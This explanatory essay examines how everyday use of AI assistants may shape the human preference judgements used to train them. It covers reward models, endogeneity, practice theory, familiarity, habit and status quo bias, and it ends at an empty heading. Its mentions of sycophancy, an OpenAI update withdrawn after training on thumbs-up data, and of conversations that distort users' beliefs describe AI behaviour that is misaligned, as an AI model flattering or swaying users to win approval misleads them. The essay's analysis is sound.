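# How using an AI assistant shapes the user preferences it is trained on

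## How users' judgements become training data

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, which are programs that learn to generate text by training on a very large body of writing. This training makes a model fluent but not yet useful as an assistant, so developers train it further in a stage called post-training. Part of post-training uses preference judgements, in which a person says that one answer is better than another, or gives a single answer a rating or thumbs-up. Developers rely on these judgements because nobody can write a formula for a good reply to a worried customer, but most people can pick the better of two replies.

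Many of the people who give these judgements already use an assistant every day. If that use has changed what they like to read, a developer who trains on their judgements is partly measuring the product's effect on its users. Direct evidence on this is limited, and most studies test only one step of the argument.

Suppose a person has drafted all her work emails with an assistant for six months. A colleague asks to move a deadline, and the assistant's developer shows her two replies and asks which is better. Draft A thanks the colleague for getting in touch, lists the new dates in three bullet points and closes with an offer to talk it through. Draft B is one line, "Friday is fine, thanks", close to what she would have typed a year ago. She picks A. The developer would like to treat her choice as information about the drafts, but six months of using the assistant may also have influenced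 it.

### From a choice to a score

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company post-trains its models. OpenAI first fine-tunes a model on example answers written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with a set of reward signals, and training makes highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers.

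People cannot read every answer that a training run produces, so developers train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. It gives each answer a single number, its score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that a person prefers A to B is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores:

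$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives draft A a score of 1.5 and draft B a score of 0.5. The formula turns this difference of 1 into a probability of 0.73, so A should win about 73 comparisons in 100. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, because the formula uses only the difference between them.

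Training fits the scores to recorded choices. For each comparison, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the chosen answer. The penalty is 0.31 if the email writer picks A and 1.31 if she picks B. If she picks B, the next adjustment narrows the gap between the scores.

The scores therefore don't measure answers against an absolute standard. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer can be wrong, just less wrong than the other. Raters often mark how strongly they prefer an answer on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce this to a win or loss before training. The standard formula also has no term for the rater, so it gives an answer the same score for every reader.

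Much of what a single judgement records is specific to the person or the moment, so a reward model predicts it only loosely. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the chat characters it runs on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In one experiment, three annotators judged each pair of replies for how engaging they were. A reward model trained on one randomly chosen label per pair matched a single annotator's label about 60% of the time, up from 59% before training on these labels. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, it matched their verdict about 71% of the time, up from 67%.

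Developers can use the finished reward model to rate answers during reinforcement learning, or to pick the best of several candidate answers as examples for further fine-tuning. Another method, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, using the same logistic function in its loss.

### Where the judgements come from

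Hired raters remain the main documented source of preference data. According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the preference datasets for the most popular models. A developer contracts a data company, agrees on instructions covering priorities and corner cases, and receives the data in weekly batches. A contract of about $500,000, which Lambert considers small, might run for six weeks. At Meta, Nie and colleagues used the preferences of trained annotators as their primary reward signal. Such raters follow guidelines and judge requests that somebody else may have written, which partly separates their judgements from their own habits. But a person who reads assistant answers all day for pay has a great deal of exposure, meaning experience of assistant output before giving a judgement, and may well use an assistant at home too.

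Developers also ask users to choose between two answers shown side by side in the product. Lambert reproduces an example from ChatGPT and notes that some applications use the results for training, while others use them only to compare models. OpenAI lists side-by-side preferences among the things it measures in small tests before a launch. The email writer's choice is a judgement of this kind. Developers prefer to collect judgements on answers from the model they are training or a closely related one, so a reply like draft B enters the comparison only if the assistant writes one.

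Thumbs-up buttons and emoji reactions take less effort from users and give developers far more data, but each one rates a single answer without comparing it to another. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest public account, based on work on Meta's general assistant. The team trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give an answer a heart, the "Love" reaction, which users did for about 0.1% of messages. The combined reward gave hearts a weight of 0.1 or 0.3, alongside 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, both judged by annotators. In a live test, the rate of hearts rose by 9.7% with the lower weight and 28% with the higher one. Nie and colleagues were more cautious after one of their experiments failed. They found that users tend to skip the thumbs-up on an early clarifying question and give it at the end of a conversation,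 where pleasantries are common. They now use thumbs data to help select training examples, but not as a direct reward. OpenAI used thumbs data as an additional reward signal in an April 2025 update, which it withdrew within days.

The remaining source is conversation itself. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a model classify the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. About 26.5% of the messages repeated an earlier request with feedback, such as asking for more detail, and only 1.25% expressed praise. For each repeated request, the researchers had a model rewrite the original answer using the feedback. They filtered out poor rewrites and treated the rest as preferred to the originals, which produced training pairs without users having compared any answers. The study shows that the method works on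 a small research model, but not that commercial assistants depend on it.

Economists distinguish stated preferences from revealed ones. A stated preference is what a person says she prefers when asked, for example by clicking on draft A or giving a thumbs-up. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what she does, such as copying the draft, returning the next day, or asking for a shorter version. This inference requires an assumption about why she acted. If the email writer sends draft A unaltered, she may think it excellent, or she may be short of time. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) explicitly assumes that when a user asks for a change, the next answer will on average satisfy her more than the last one did. The paper acknowledges that a single request may reflect a new topic or a factual correction, and it tests the idea only on 40 simulated users.

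How much each source contributes to the newest models is hard to establish. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a common minimum for what developers disclose. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning. Chats may enter training when a user sends feedback through the thumbs buttons or otherwise gives permission, and Anthropic may add data from its own employees' use of internal models. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI reports that it did not train the model on interactions with Astra itself, which it had yet to release, but did train it on interactions with its other products. Conversations in ChatGPT and Codex may serve as training data unless the user opts out. Any judgements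 in that material come from people whose habits formed on Astra's predecessors. Neither company gives quantities for feedback. According to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, no provider had named the specific websites it crawls.

Models now write a good deal of the feedback. Lambert considers the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models unknown. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study led from Anthropic, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) say post-training has moved well beyond human feedback alone, often using synthetic data that models generate from written principles, though human feedback "continues to play a central role". For tasks where no program can check the answer, *JudgmentBench* (2026) names preferences and rubrics (lists of criteria for marking an answer) as the two dominant forms of supervision.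 Rubrics can themselves rest on human choices. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), a model writes the rubric and earns part of its reward when the rubric's ranking of two reports matches human annotators' preference. A shift in human taste could therefore affect training through such a rubric, even if no human judges the final answers.

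### Two senses of "endogenous"

Economists call a preference endogenous if it is used to evaluate an arrangement that helped produce it. People usually assess an arrangement by taking wants as given and asking how well it satisfies them. If the arrangement also produces those wants, high satisfaction is weaker evidence in its favour, because it could score well by leading people to want what it supplies. The email writer's preference for draft A is endogenous if it comes partly from six months of reading such drafts.

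In statistics, an explanatory variable is endogenous when it is correlated with the error term, the part of the outcome that the model leaves unexplained. The variable's estimated effect then includes some of the effect of the factors in the error term. A common cause is an omitted factor that influences the outcome and varies with the explanatory variable.

The two senses meet in the reward model. Suppose that the log-odds of person *i* choosing A over B are

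$$[q(A) - q(B)] + h_i\,[s(A) - s(B)]$$

where *q* is the appeal of a draft to someone with no exposure, *s* is how closely it follows the assistant's usual style, and *h* is the pull that past use has given that style for this person. A standard reward model sees the text and the choice but has no *h*. The habit term drops into the error, and the error is then correlated with features of the text, bullet points and closing offers among them. Let the two drafts be equally good to a newcomer, let A be one unit closer to the house style, and let *h* be 0 for newcomers and 1 for daily users. Newcomers split evenly and daily users choose A 73% of the time. A developer who pools equal numbers of both sees A win about 62% of comparisons and fits a score difference of 0.47. The reward model now credits draft A with an advantage that, by construction, lies entirely in the habits of half the readers.

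Whether that is an error depends on how the developer uses the score. 62% is exactly right as a forecast of what this mixture of people will choose. It misleads only when the developer treats it as a measure of the draft's quality apart from the product's influence, or applies it to people with a different history.

Either sense can apply without the other. A researcher who recorded each person's exposure and fitted *h* could remove the habit term from the error, but the daily users' taste would still be a product of the assistant. The correlation can also arise when nobody's taste has changed. Nie and colleagues found a small case of this. Their models of user signals gave too much weight to the user's mood in earlier turns and too little to the quality of the last reply, so an answer could score higher because of goodwill that had built up before it. This happened within single conversations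 and isn't evidence about months of use.

### Four claims that people run together

The worry that using an AI assistant shapes people's judgements involves at least four separate claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

Construction is the claim that people form a judgement when they are asked for it. The email writer may have had no view about closing offers until she saw the two drafts, and then chose one because of their order or the neatness of the bullet points. A fair test would be to ask her again a week later with the order reversed. If she now prefers the other draft, she had no settled taste for the six months to have shaped, though her routine could still influence which features she notices.

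Selection affects which users are left to ask and which tasks they can be asked about. People who disliked the assistant's emails may have given up in the second month, and those who stayed may bring it only the emails it handles well. The remaining users could then favour draft A even if nobody's taste had changed. Feedback buttons add a second layer of selection. Han and colleagues found that hearts clustered in recommendations, personal writing and conversations in which users bonded with the assistant.

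Change is the claim that repeated use alters what a given person prefers, so that the email writer would have picked draft B six months earlier. A survey of current users cannot distinguish this from selection. That requires measuring the same people before and after use, or an experiment that assigns use at random. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions became more common in feedback that Claude users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not tell whether different people had begun to send feedback or the same people had come to trust the assistant more. The cause is also unclear when reward models go out of date. Nie and colleagues report that a reward model at Meta, trained on comparisons up to September 2024, predicted 72.5% of the choices in the latest batch from that period but only 56–57% in the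 next three batches. Annotators' preferences may have changed, but the chat models and the conversations were changing as well.

Amplification is the claim that training on the result strengthens the effect. The developer trains the next assistant on choices like the email writer's, the assistant writes more drafts like draft A, and users read more of them before the next round of questions. Evidence for amplification has to cover at least two rounds of training and judgement. Amplification can happen without anyone's preferences changing. If each new version drives away a few more people who like one-line emails, draft A will win by a wider margin each time the developer asks.

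## The theory that practices create wants

The sociology of consumption, which studies why people want and use the things they do, offers one account of how six months with an assistant could have changed what the email writer prefers. In *Consumption and Theories of Practice* (2005), the sociologist Alan Warde argued that wants come from practices. A practice is a shared, recurring way of doing something, such as cooking, driving or office correspondence, with its own tools, skills and standards for doing it well. A routine is one person's regular performance of a practice, such as the email writer's way of getting through her inbox with an assistant.

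Warde was arguing against the idea that people have a private, fairly stable set of beliefs and desires and select from it to decide what to do. Welch and Warde (2015), in *Theories of Practice and Sustainable Consumption*, call this the portfolio model, a term they take from Barry Hindess. Much of the thinking behind preference data fits this model. A developer who shows the email writer two drafts assumes that she consults an existing taste in emails and reports the result with some noise.

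Warde's main example is motoring. Hewer, Hamilton and Jafari (2015), in *Introduction*, a survey of research on practices, explain that for Warde, what motorists want comes from the conventions and enthusiasms of driving, not from individual taste or social class. Somebody who has never driven has no opinion about winter tyres, but will form one after a few years of commuting by car. They quote his conclusion: "Practices, rather than individual desires, we might say, create wants." Later writers tend to drop the hedge "we might say". Evans (2019), in *What is consumption, where has it been going*, applies the idea to canoeing and hiking. People need specialised equipment to do either one properly, even though both can look like an escape from buying things.

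### What belongs to a practice

Warde drew on earlier work, including *Distinction*, Pierre Bourdieu's 1979 study of taste in France. Bourdieu used the word habitus for the lasting dispositions that people acquire from their upbringing and circumstances, which make some things seem natural or tasteful to them before they have thought about them. Warde keeps the idea that people learn their tastes from others and seldom reflect on them. But while Bourdieu traced differences in taste largely to class, Warde, according to Southerton, Rollason and colleagues (2025) in *Re-viewed*, looks to how each practice is organised and the different positions people have in it. The email writer's unease about sounding too formal may belong to her habitus, in which case she brought it to the job long before she had an assistant.

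The part of the theory most relevant to wants comes from the philosopher Theodore Schatzki. As Røpke (2008) explains in *Theories of practice*, Schatzki holds that three things link the actions in a practice. People share an understanding of what to do and say, follow explicit rules and instructions, and take on a "teleoaffective structure", meaning the ends, purposes, emotions and moods that go with the activity. Warde renamed these understandings, procedures and engagements. *Spaces of practices and of large social phenomena* describes the ends and emotions as "enjoined and acceptable", so a practice requires some and permits others. For example, someone writing office email must want the reader to understand the message, and may also want to seem friendly. She picked up both aims from the practice when she started writing office email, along with a readiness to feel embarrassed if a reply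 sounds curt.

Andreas Reckwitz goes further and counts desiring among the routine activities that make up a practice. In the passages that Hewer and colleagues quote, he calls the individual a "carrier" of the practice and treats ways of understanding and desiring as features of the practice rather than of the person. On his view, the wish for a well-written email is part of the practice of office correspondence.

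Elizabeth Shove and Mika Pantzar shortened these lists to materials, competences and meanings. Their best-known case is Nordic walking. Røpke recounts that walking, sticks and the idea that exercise is healthy were already familiar, and that the new practice combined them. People who could walk well without sticks now wanted a pair. In the email example, the materials include the mail program and the assistant, the competences include writing a prompt and noticing when a draft gets a date wrong, and the meanings include politeness and respect for a colleague's time. The boundary between materials and competences can move. Røpke describes how new tools and materials for home improvement let people do jobs that had once required a tradesman's skill. An assistant likewise takes over part of the skill of writing and leaves the user with more of the choosing.

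### From joining in to wanting

Put together, these ideas describe how a practice could produce a want, starting before the person has any taste for what it involves.

She first has to take the practice up, which practice theorists call recruitment. Røpke stresses accident and access. People can only take up the practices they come across, their earlier experience affects which ones they are open to, and a new practice has to displace an old one because time is short. The email writer might start using the assistant because her employer installed it, her colleagues already use it, and she has thirty emails to answer by noon, whether or not she likes how it writes. Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, found similar reasons in interviews with 36 graduate student workers at a large American university. Seventeen justified their continued use of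 language models by citing institutional demands, and fifteen by citing what their peers did.

Next she learns what counts as doing it well. Røpke describes a practitioner's "career", in which experience builds skill, gives the activity new meaning and may require more advanced equipment. In her first month, the email writer judges a draft by whether it says what she meant. By the third month, she has noticed that her colleagues' replies list dates in bullet points and end with an offer to talk, perhaps because the same assistant wrote many of them. Her old one-line replies now start to seem brusque to her.

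She then needs the right equipment, because Warde holds that a competent practitioner must have suitable tools and services, as well as give the activity enough attention. If the standard is now a courteous, structured reply to each of thirty emails, she can't type them all herself before noon, so she depends on the assistant to meet a standard it helped raise.

Finally, she wants what a competent practitioner wants. When the developer shows her the two drafts, she picks A because it now looks to her like a good office email. Nobody has persuaded her, and she may not notice that her taste has changed. Individual habit could lead to the same choice without any shared standard, so the choice alone doesn't show that the practice was responsible.

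The sequence can also stop partway. Røpke reports that amateur photographers who moved to digital cameras needed new skills, but their conventions about what makes a good picture seem to have survived, at least in the short term. The email writer could change how she produces emails but keep her old idea of a good one. She would then cut draft A down to a line before sending it.

Warde also does not think that producers can simply create the wants they would like people to have. In his view, shared conventions partly protect people from marketing, and most innovations fail, although producers do try to shape practices to suit their commercial interests. If people in an office found an assistant's closing offers tiresome, their colleagues would be somewhat less likely to acquire a taste for them. Evans complains that research on practices has moved away from older questions about capitalism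 and consumer culture. Those questions matter here because the company that supplies the assistant also collects users' judgements and decides how to train on them.

Warde's claim is about practices, though, and an assistant is only one piece of equipment used in them. Office email had bullet points and closing courtesies long before ChatGPT, so the email writer could have learned to like draft A from her colleagues' unaided writing. The assistant shaped her preference only if it changed office email or drew her into a new practice, such as prompting and choosing among drafts. Southerton and colleagues acknowledge that new digital practices are hard to identify because so many resemble established ones.

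If practices create wants, an assistant's effect on preferences can be hard to measure. Schatzki distinguishes a practice as an entity, such as office email with its history and conventions, from people's individual performances of it. Each performance differs slightly, and over time these differences can change the entity. If assistant-written emails shift the standard for a whole office, a colleague who has never used the assistant may also come to find one-line replies brusque. A researcher who compared users with non-users in that office would then find little difference and could wrongly conclude that the assistant had changed nobody's taste. Comparing offices that have assistants with offices that don't would be more informative.

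### A strong and a moderate reading

The slogan that practices create wants can mean that no want exists apart from a practice, and Reckwitz's language suggests this reading. Welch and Warde repeat Warde's statement that "wants are fulfilled only in practice", but this describes how people satisfy wants, and it would be true even if some wants came from outside practices.

Under this strong reading, no rater is neutral. The formula in the previous section used *q* for a draft's appeal to someone with no exposure to the assistant. That person has still written office email, text messages and school essays, and her taste is as much a product of practices as the email writer's. A developer could ask which practices had shaped a judgement, but every judgement would have been shaped by some. It would also no longer be a special criticism of preference data from assistant users that use had shaped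 their preferences, because practices would have shaped everyone's.

The strong reading is hard to believe. A baby wants milk before it has joined any practice, and the email writer's wish to be home by six doesn't depend on the conventions of correspondence. A defender can say that practices turn a vague need into a specific want, such as a want for a cappuccino or a draft with bullet points. That is plausible, but it means that part of the want existed before the practice.

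On the moderate reading, practices supply the standards by which people compare options, while people bring their own aims, temperaments and histories. This is closer to what practice theorists generally hold. According to *Practices and People* (Schatzki, 2017), most of them think there is always more to people than what they derive from the practices they take part in.

A small change to the earlier formula shows what the moderate reading implies for a preference judgement. Suppose the email writer attends only to courtesy, *c*, and brevity, *b*, and gives them weights that depend on the practice, *p*. Her log-odds of choosing A over B are

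$$w_c(p)\,[c(A) - c(B)] + w_b(p)\,[b(A) - b(B)]$$

Draft A is one unit more courteous than draft B, and draft B is one unit briefer. When she writes to clients, courtesy has a weight of 1.5 and brevity 0.5, so the log-odds of picking A are 1 and she picks it 73% of the time. When she writes to her own team, the weights are reversed, so the log-odds are −1 and she picks A 27% of the time. The drafts and her character are the same in both cases. A developer who pooled equal numbers of choices from each case would see an even split and score the drafts as equally good, which is wrong for both clients and the team.

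A reward model can avoid this mistake when the request reveals the practice, because it takes the request as input along with the answer. If she mentions that she is writing to a client, the model can learn to favour draft A for requests of that kind. If she only pastes in the message and asks for a reply, the model may not have enough information to identify the practice. Either way, it has no record of her past exposure.

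### Practices that improve their participants' wants

A practice may distort what people want, but Alasdair MacIntyre, whom Welch and Warde include among the theorists of practice, gives reasons to expect the opposite in some cases. In *After Virtue* (1981) he imagines an adult who teaches a clever child chess by giving the child sweets for playing and more for winning. At first the child cares only about the sweets and has every reason to cheat. The adult hopes the child will eventually care about things that only chess and games like it can offer, such as a certain kind of analytical skill and strategic imagination, which a player doesn't gain by cheating.

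MacIntyre calls them goods internal to the practice. People can also get external goods, such as money and status, in other ways. The child didn't want the internal goods of chess before learning to play and could hardly have understood them. So the practice created a want, and most people would say the child is better off for it. MacIntyre also argues that people without experience of a practice are poor judges of its internal goods. If he is right, developers shouldn't treat newcomers' choices as the unbiased standard. The habit term *h* from the previous section covers everything past use added to the appeal of the assistant's style, and some of that could be learning.

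Draft A shows how the two can mix. After reading a few hundred drafts, the email writer may have noticed that a list of dates prevents a week of confused follow-up messages. If so, she has learned something true about correspondence, and her liking for the bullet points is an improvement. Her liking for the closing offer may come only from having seen one in every draft. Her click on A records both preferences. Somebody would have to vary the features one at a time, or check which of them helped her colleagues, to separate the two.

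MacIntyre probably wouldn't count office email as a practice. He uses the word more narrowly than Warde, for complex cooperative activities with standards of excellence that participants can extend. He includes chess, farming and architecture, but not noughts and crosses or bricklaying. Good writing is a better candidate than email, and people who let an assistant draft everything may do little of it themselves. One of the doctoral students whom Viana and colleagues interviewed had relied on ChatGPT for statistical programming and then found that they had forgotten how to set up even a data frame, a basic table of data. The same student said that "the point of writing an essay is not having the essay" and that its value lay in the work of thinking it through, which is close to MacIntyre's idea of an internal good. Another student, who spoke English as a foreign language, relied on the assistant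 less as their English improved. These are two people's recollections, but they suggest that the skills people need to judge an answer well can either decline or grow while they use an assistant.

### How an assistant becomes ordinary

Domestication theory describes how a single technology becomes part of daily life. Its name compares the technology to a wild animal that people tame. Viana and colleagues summarise its four phases. In appropriation people acquire the technology, in objectification they give it a place, in incorporation they build it into their routines, and in conversion they use it to show others who they are. The email writer gets an account, keeps the assistant open beside her inbox, starts each morning with it and eventually becomes known in the office as someone who is good with AI.

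Røpke explains that Shove and her colleagues preferred to study practices partly because "domestication" suggests a process that ends and partly because people use things in combination. Viana and colleagues also question whether the process ends when people use language models. Televisions and household appliances stayed much the same once people had got used to them at home, whereas an assistant's answers vary and its developer keeps replacing the model behind it. Viana and colleagues describe a recurring cycle rather than a final settled state. A failure makes the user aware of a risk, she finds some way to limit it, and she justifies living with the remaining risk until the next failure.

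Of the 36 people Viana and colleagues interviewed, 35 described made-up or false output, 28 described overreliance, and 22 had given up on language models for particular tasks while keeping them for others. Almost all still used the models, and 29 justified this by citing efficiency. Viana and colleagues conclude that continued use is poor evidence of satisfaction. This gives a developer weaker grounds for inferring the email writer's preferences from her daily return, since she may come back because of the thirty emails. The interviews also count against a simple version of practice theory in which routine users seldom reflect, because 35 participants had set deliberate limits on their use. However, the interviewers asked about reliance and trust, and people can often give reasons for a routine when asked, even if they rarely think about it otherwise.

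*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) looked for domestication on a larger scale. It analysed 137,154 posts by 89,346 users on Reddit's ChatGPT forum between December 2022 and November 2025. Among 5,568 requests for help, the share asking how to use ChatGPT or for guidance fell from 61% in January 2023 to 26% in November 2025, while the share reporting that it was not working as expected rose from 17% to 32%. Users can only report this once they have expectations, so the shift fits the step in which practitioners learn a standard.

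Selection could explain much of this shift, since different people may have been posting by 2025. The product had also changed, and people post about what they find noteworthy.

Forum posts about emotional support and about attachment to ChatGPT began to rise soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. In the week after GPT-5 arrived in August 2025, 27% of all posts expressed hatred of a product version, objected to the removal of GPT-4o or mourned lost conversations. At least 30% of these complaints involved emotional engagement, although a study of ChatGPT usage cited by Dai and colleagues found that about 1.9% of messages concerned companionship and social-emotional issues. Some users may have formed a practice around GPT-4o and judged GPT-5 by the standards they had learned from it. But they may also have liked GPT-4o from their first conversation, and we can't tell from the posts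 which explanation is right.

### Objections

Two people in the same office can use the same assistant for the same six months and still disagree about draft A. Warde explains such differences by arguing that people take part in the same practice on different terms. In passages that Southerton and colleagues quote, he lists past experience, technical knowledge, resources and encouragement from others among the reasons, and he points to how long women had restricted access to driving. Reckwitz adds that each individual is a "unique crossing point of practices". The email writer's colleague may also write poetry and have learned from it to dislike padding.

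People's past practices explain why those who share a practice still differ, but they don't predict how. Anyone can find some practice in a person's past that fits the taste they are trying to explain. This explanation also leaves out temperament, since some people were impatient with pleasantries as children. Only the moderate reading of the theory allows for temperament, which is a good reason to prefer it.

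It is also hard to tell whether a practice created a want or helped a person discover one she already had. Perhaps the email writer always preferred structured, courteous messages but lacked the time to write them. A defender of Warde can answer that nobody could have wanted Nordic walking sticks before Nordic walking existed. That is true of wants described so specifically, but the walkers may always have liked vigorous exercise in company, in which case the practice only gave them a new way to get it.

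The two possibilities make different predictions. Suppose a researcher gave one group of newcomers an assistant that writes long, courteous emails and another group an assistant that writes terse ones. If use only helps people discover tastes they already had, both groups should end up with similar mixes of preferences, provided everyone had a fair chance to try both styles. If use creates the taste, each group's preferences should shift towards its own assistant's style. The theory of practices doesn't settle which would happen, and neither would a survey finding that users are satisfied, since both accounts predict that.

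The most damaging objection is that the theory may be impossible to refute. Røpke concedes that researchers have little guidance on where one practice ends and another begins. The activity has to make sense to the people involved as a single thing, but beyond that researchers set the boundary according to the purpose of their study. If the email writer judges two drafts differently on Monday and Tuesday, a researcher can say she was engaged in two practices, and if she judges them alike, that she was engaged in one, so either result fits the theory.

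Nicolini's *Practice theory as a package of theory, method and vocabulary* defends practice theory as mainly an orientation for studying social life, with method at its centre. An orientation should be judged by whether it helps researchers notice things they would otherwise miss. Practice theory often does, as with the point about non-users in the same office. But an orientation isn't evidence that anything happened, so someone who accepts this defence can't also cite the theory to support the claim that six months of use changed the email writer's preferences. That claim needs a hypothesis that specifies the practices in advance and could turn out to be false.

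### A prediction that could fail

One such hypothesis is that the same person will judge the same answer differently in different practices. As stated, it is too easy to confirm, because the portfolio model also predicts it. The email writer may prefer draft A for clients and draft B for her team simply because clients need more explanation.

A better test would vary where she uses the assistant. Suppose an employer randomly assigns her to use it for client emails but not for messages to her team, and assigns a colleague to do the reverse. After six months, a researcher asks both to choose between the same pairs of drafts for each kind of message. If people acquire a taste as part of a practice, she should have moved towards the assistant's style mainly for clients, and her colleague mainly for the team. Clients need the same amount of explanation from both, so their needs can't account for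 the difference. If both moved equally towards the style for both kinds of message, a general effect such as familiarity would be the better explanation. If neither moved, practice theory would have no change to explain.

The studies by Dai and by Viana offer indirect evidence at best. Dai and colleagues compared posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support with posts about using it for companionship, excluding posts about both. Only 1.0% of the support posts mentioned a recent decline in quality, compared with 6.6% of the companionship posts. People who use ChatGPT for both purposes may therefore hold it to a different standard for each. But only 446 users had ever posted about both, so the comparison is mostly between different people, and none of them were rating the same answer.

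Viana and colleagues report that one participant would have "no hesitation" about using a language model to draft a LinkedIn message to a new contact, but thought that an AI-drafted message to an academic advisor "would feel weird". This fits the idea that networking and academic supervision have different standards. However, the participant was describing when it is acceptable to use the tool, not comparing two drafts. The participant's reason was that people should talk to an advisor in their own voices. That standard concerns who wrote the message, so the participant might have been happy with the same words if they had written them unaided.

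## Other ways in which repeated use can change a judgement

The email writer could have come to prefer draft A even if nobody in her office had changed their idea of a good email. Psychologists and economists describe several processes that can change one person's preferences with little more than repetition. Repetition may make a draft more pleasant to read, or change what she does out of habit, what she compares the draft with, or how well she could write on her own. Her click on draft A doesn't show which of these happened.

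### Familiarity

In *The Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1965), the psychologist Robert Zajonc proposed that people come to like a thing more simply because they encounter it repeatedly. By "mere" exposure he meant that a person only has to be in a position to perceive the thing, without having to use it, learn about it or get a reward. His stronger evidence came from experiments in which he controlled how often people saw nonsense words and symbols, then measured how favourable these seemed. He also noted that favourable words are more common than unfavourable ones ("fresh" appears 12 times as often as "stale"), but this may just be because people prefer to write about pleasant things.

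In six months the email writer has read about 4,000 drafts with the same kind of greeting, bullet points and closing offer. If Zajonc is right, each draft has made the style slightly more pleasant to her. When the developer asks, she sincerely says that draft A reads better. She will probably attribute this to its clarity, not to having read so many drafts like it.

Simply Psychology's *Mere Exposure Effect* describes a curve in which the first few exposures matter most. Suppose the habit term *h* grows with the number of drafts she has read, *n*, as

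$$h(n) = 1 - e^{-n/50}$$

and the two drafts are equally good to a newcomer, with A one unit closer to the assistant's style. She picks A 50% of the time on her first day, 65% after 50 drafts, 70% after 100 and 73% after 500. At thirty emails a day, nearly all of the change happens in her first week. A developer who compared people with three months' use and people with a year's use would find no difference, and might wrongly conclude that use had no effect.

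The effect could be weaker in her case, because it is strongest when people don't notice they have seen something and don't dislike it to begin with. She reads her drafts attentively and may have found the closing offers tiresome from the start. Repetition can also cause habituation, in which a response to something weakens as it recurs, so that a phrase that once seemed warm no longer registers. Finally, the drafts arrive along with the relief of an emptier inbox, so her exposure isn't "mere", and she may like the style because she associates it with that relief.

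### Habit

Wood and Neal (2007), in *A New Look at Habits and the Habit–Goal Interface*, define habits as learned dispositions to repeat past responses, which the setting triggers directly, without a goal. Someone may begin buying a newspaper with her morning coffee because she wants the news. After enough mornings, the sight of the barista prompts the purchase whether or not she wants the news that day. In diary studies that Wood and Neal cite, about 45% of the activities people recorded were ones they repeated in the same place almost every day.

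A habit can persist after the reward has gone. In *The Pull of the Past*, Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011) gave cinema-goers fresh or stale popcorn. Habitual popcorn eaters ate equal amounts of both, and how much they liked the popcorn made little difference. They stopped doing this when Neal and colleagues moved the experiment out of the cinema.

For the email writer, the setting is her inbox at nine in the morning and the response is to open the assistant, skim the draft and press send. Six months of this strengthens the link between the two without necessarily changing her opinion of the drafts, so habit mainly affects revealed preferences. She might send a worse draft just as readily. A developer who counted unedited drafts as successes would be mistaking habit for approval.

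Habit could still affect what she says, because people often can't observe the causes of their own behaviour and infer them from what they do. She sends these drafts every day, so she might conclude that she likes them. Neal, Wood and colleagues (2012) report that people see their habits as guided by goals. But in one of the diary studies, participants thought their habits revealed less about them than their other actions did. Wood and Neal also mention that people with stronger habits were more certain of their intentions, even though those intentions didn't predict their behaviour. If the same holds for preferences, a developer who gave extra weight to confident judgements could be giving extra weight to habit.

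Some researchers reject this whole account. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) describe a rival view that specific goals drive all human actions. On that view, an unedited draft does show that the email writer wanted something, though perhaps only to finish by noon.

### The pull of the current option

People tend to keep what they have. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, showed this in experiments and also found a substantial bias in faculty members' choices of health plans and retirement programmes. *Revisiting status quo bias*, a preregistered replication with samples of 311 and 316 people, found strong support for the bias in three of four scenarios.

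One common explanation is that people judge options as gains and losses from a reference point, and that losses count for more. Suppose draft A is one unit more courteous than draft B, draft B is one unit briefer, and a loss counts twice as much as a gain. If the email writer's reference point is the assistant's style, which draft A matches, switching to B gains her one unit of brevity but loses one unit of courtesy, which counts as two. That is a net loss of 1, and she picks A 73% of the time. If her reference point is her own old style, which draft B matches, switching to A is a net loss of 1, and she picks A 27% of the time. Six months with the assistant could shift her reference point from her old style to the assistant's without changing how much she cares about courtesy or brevity.

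This effect depends on which option is current, not on how often the email writer has encountered it. A new colleague whose account gives long replies by default could show the effect on his second day, before familiarity had much influence. But a person has to know which option is current. When a developer shows the email writer two unlabelled drafts, she can tell only if she recognises the assistant's usual style. The bias should therefore be stronger when she decides whether to keep a default setting or cancel a subscription.

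Keeping the current option can also be sensible. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, point out that searching for something better takes effort. In their model, a buyer searches, makes *r* purchases from the best supplier she found, and then searches again. The best number of purchases between searches is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{g\,p}}$$

where *C* is the cost of a search, *p* is the price she finds, and *g* is the rate at which that price rises with each purchase as her information goes out of date. Suppose that trying other assistants costs the email writer as much effort as 200 emails, and that her choice gets worse by 0.01% per email. She should then compare assistants every 2,000 emails, or about every three months. Until then, her loyalty is weak evidence of bias and equally weak evidence that she has the best assistant.

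### Wanting more than one likes

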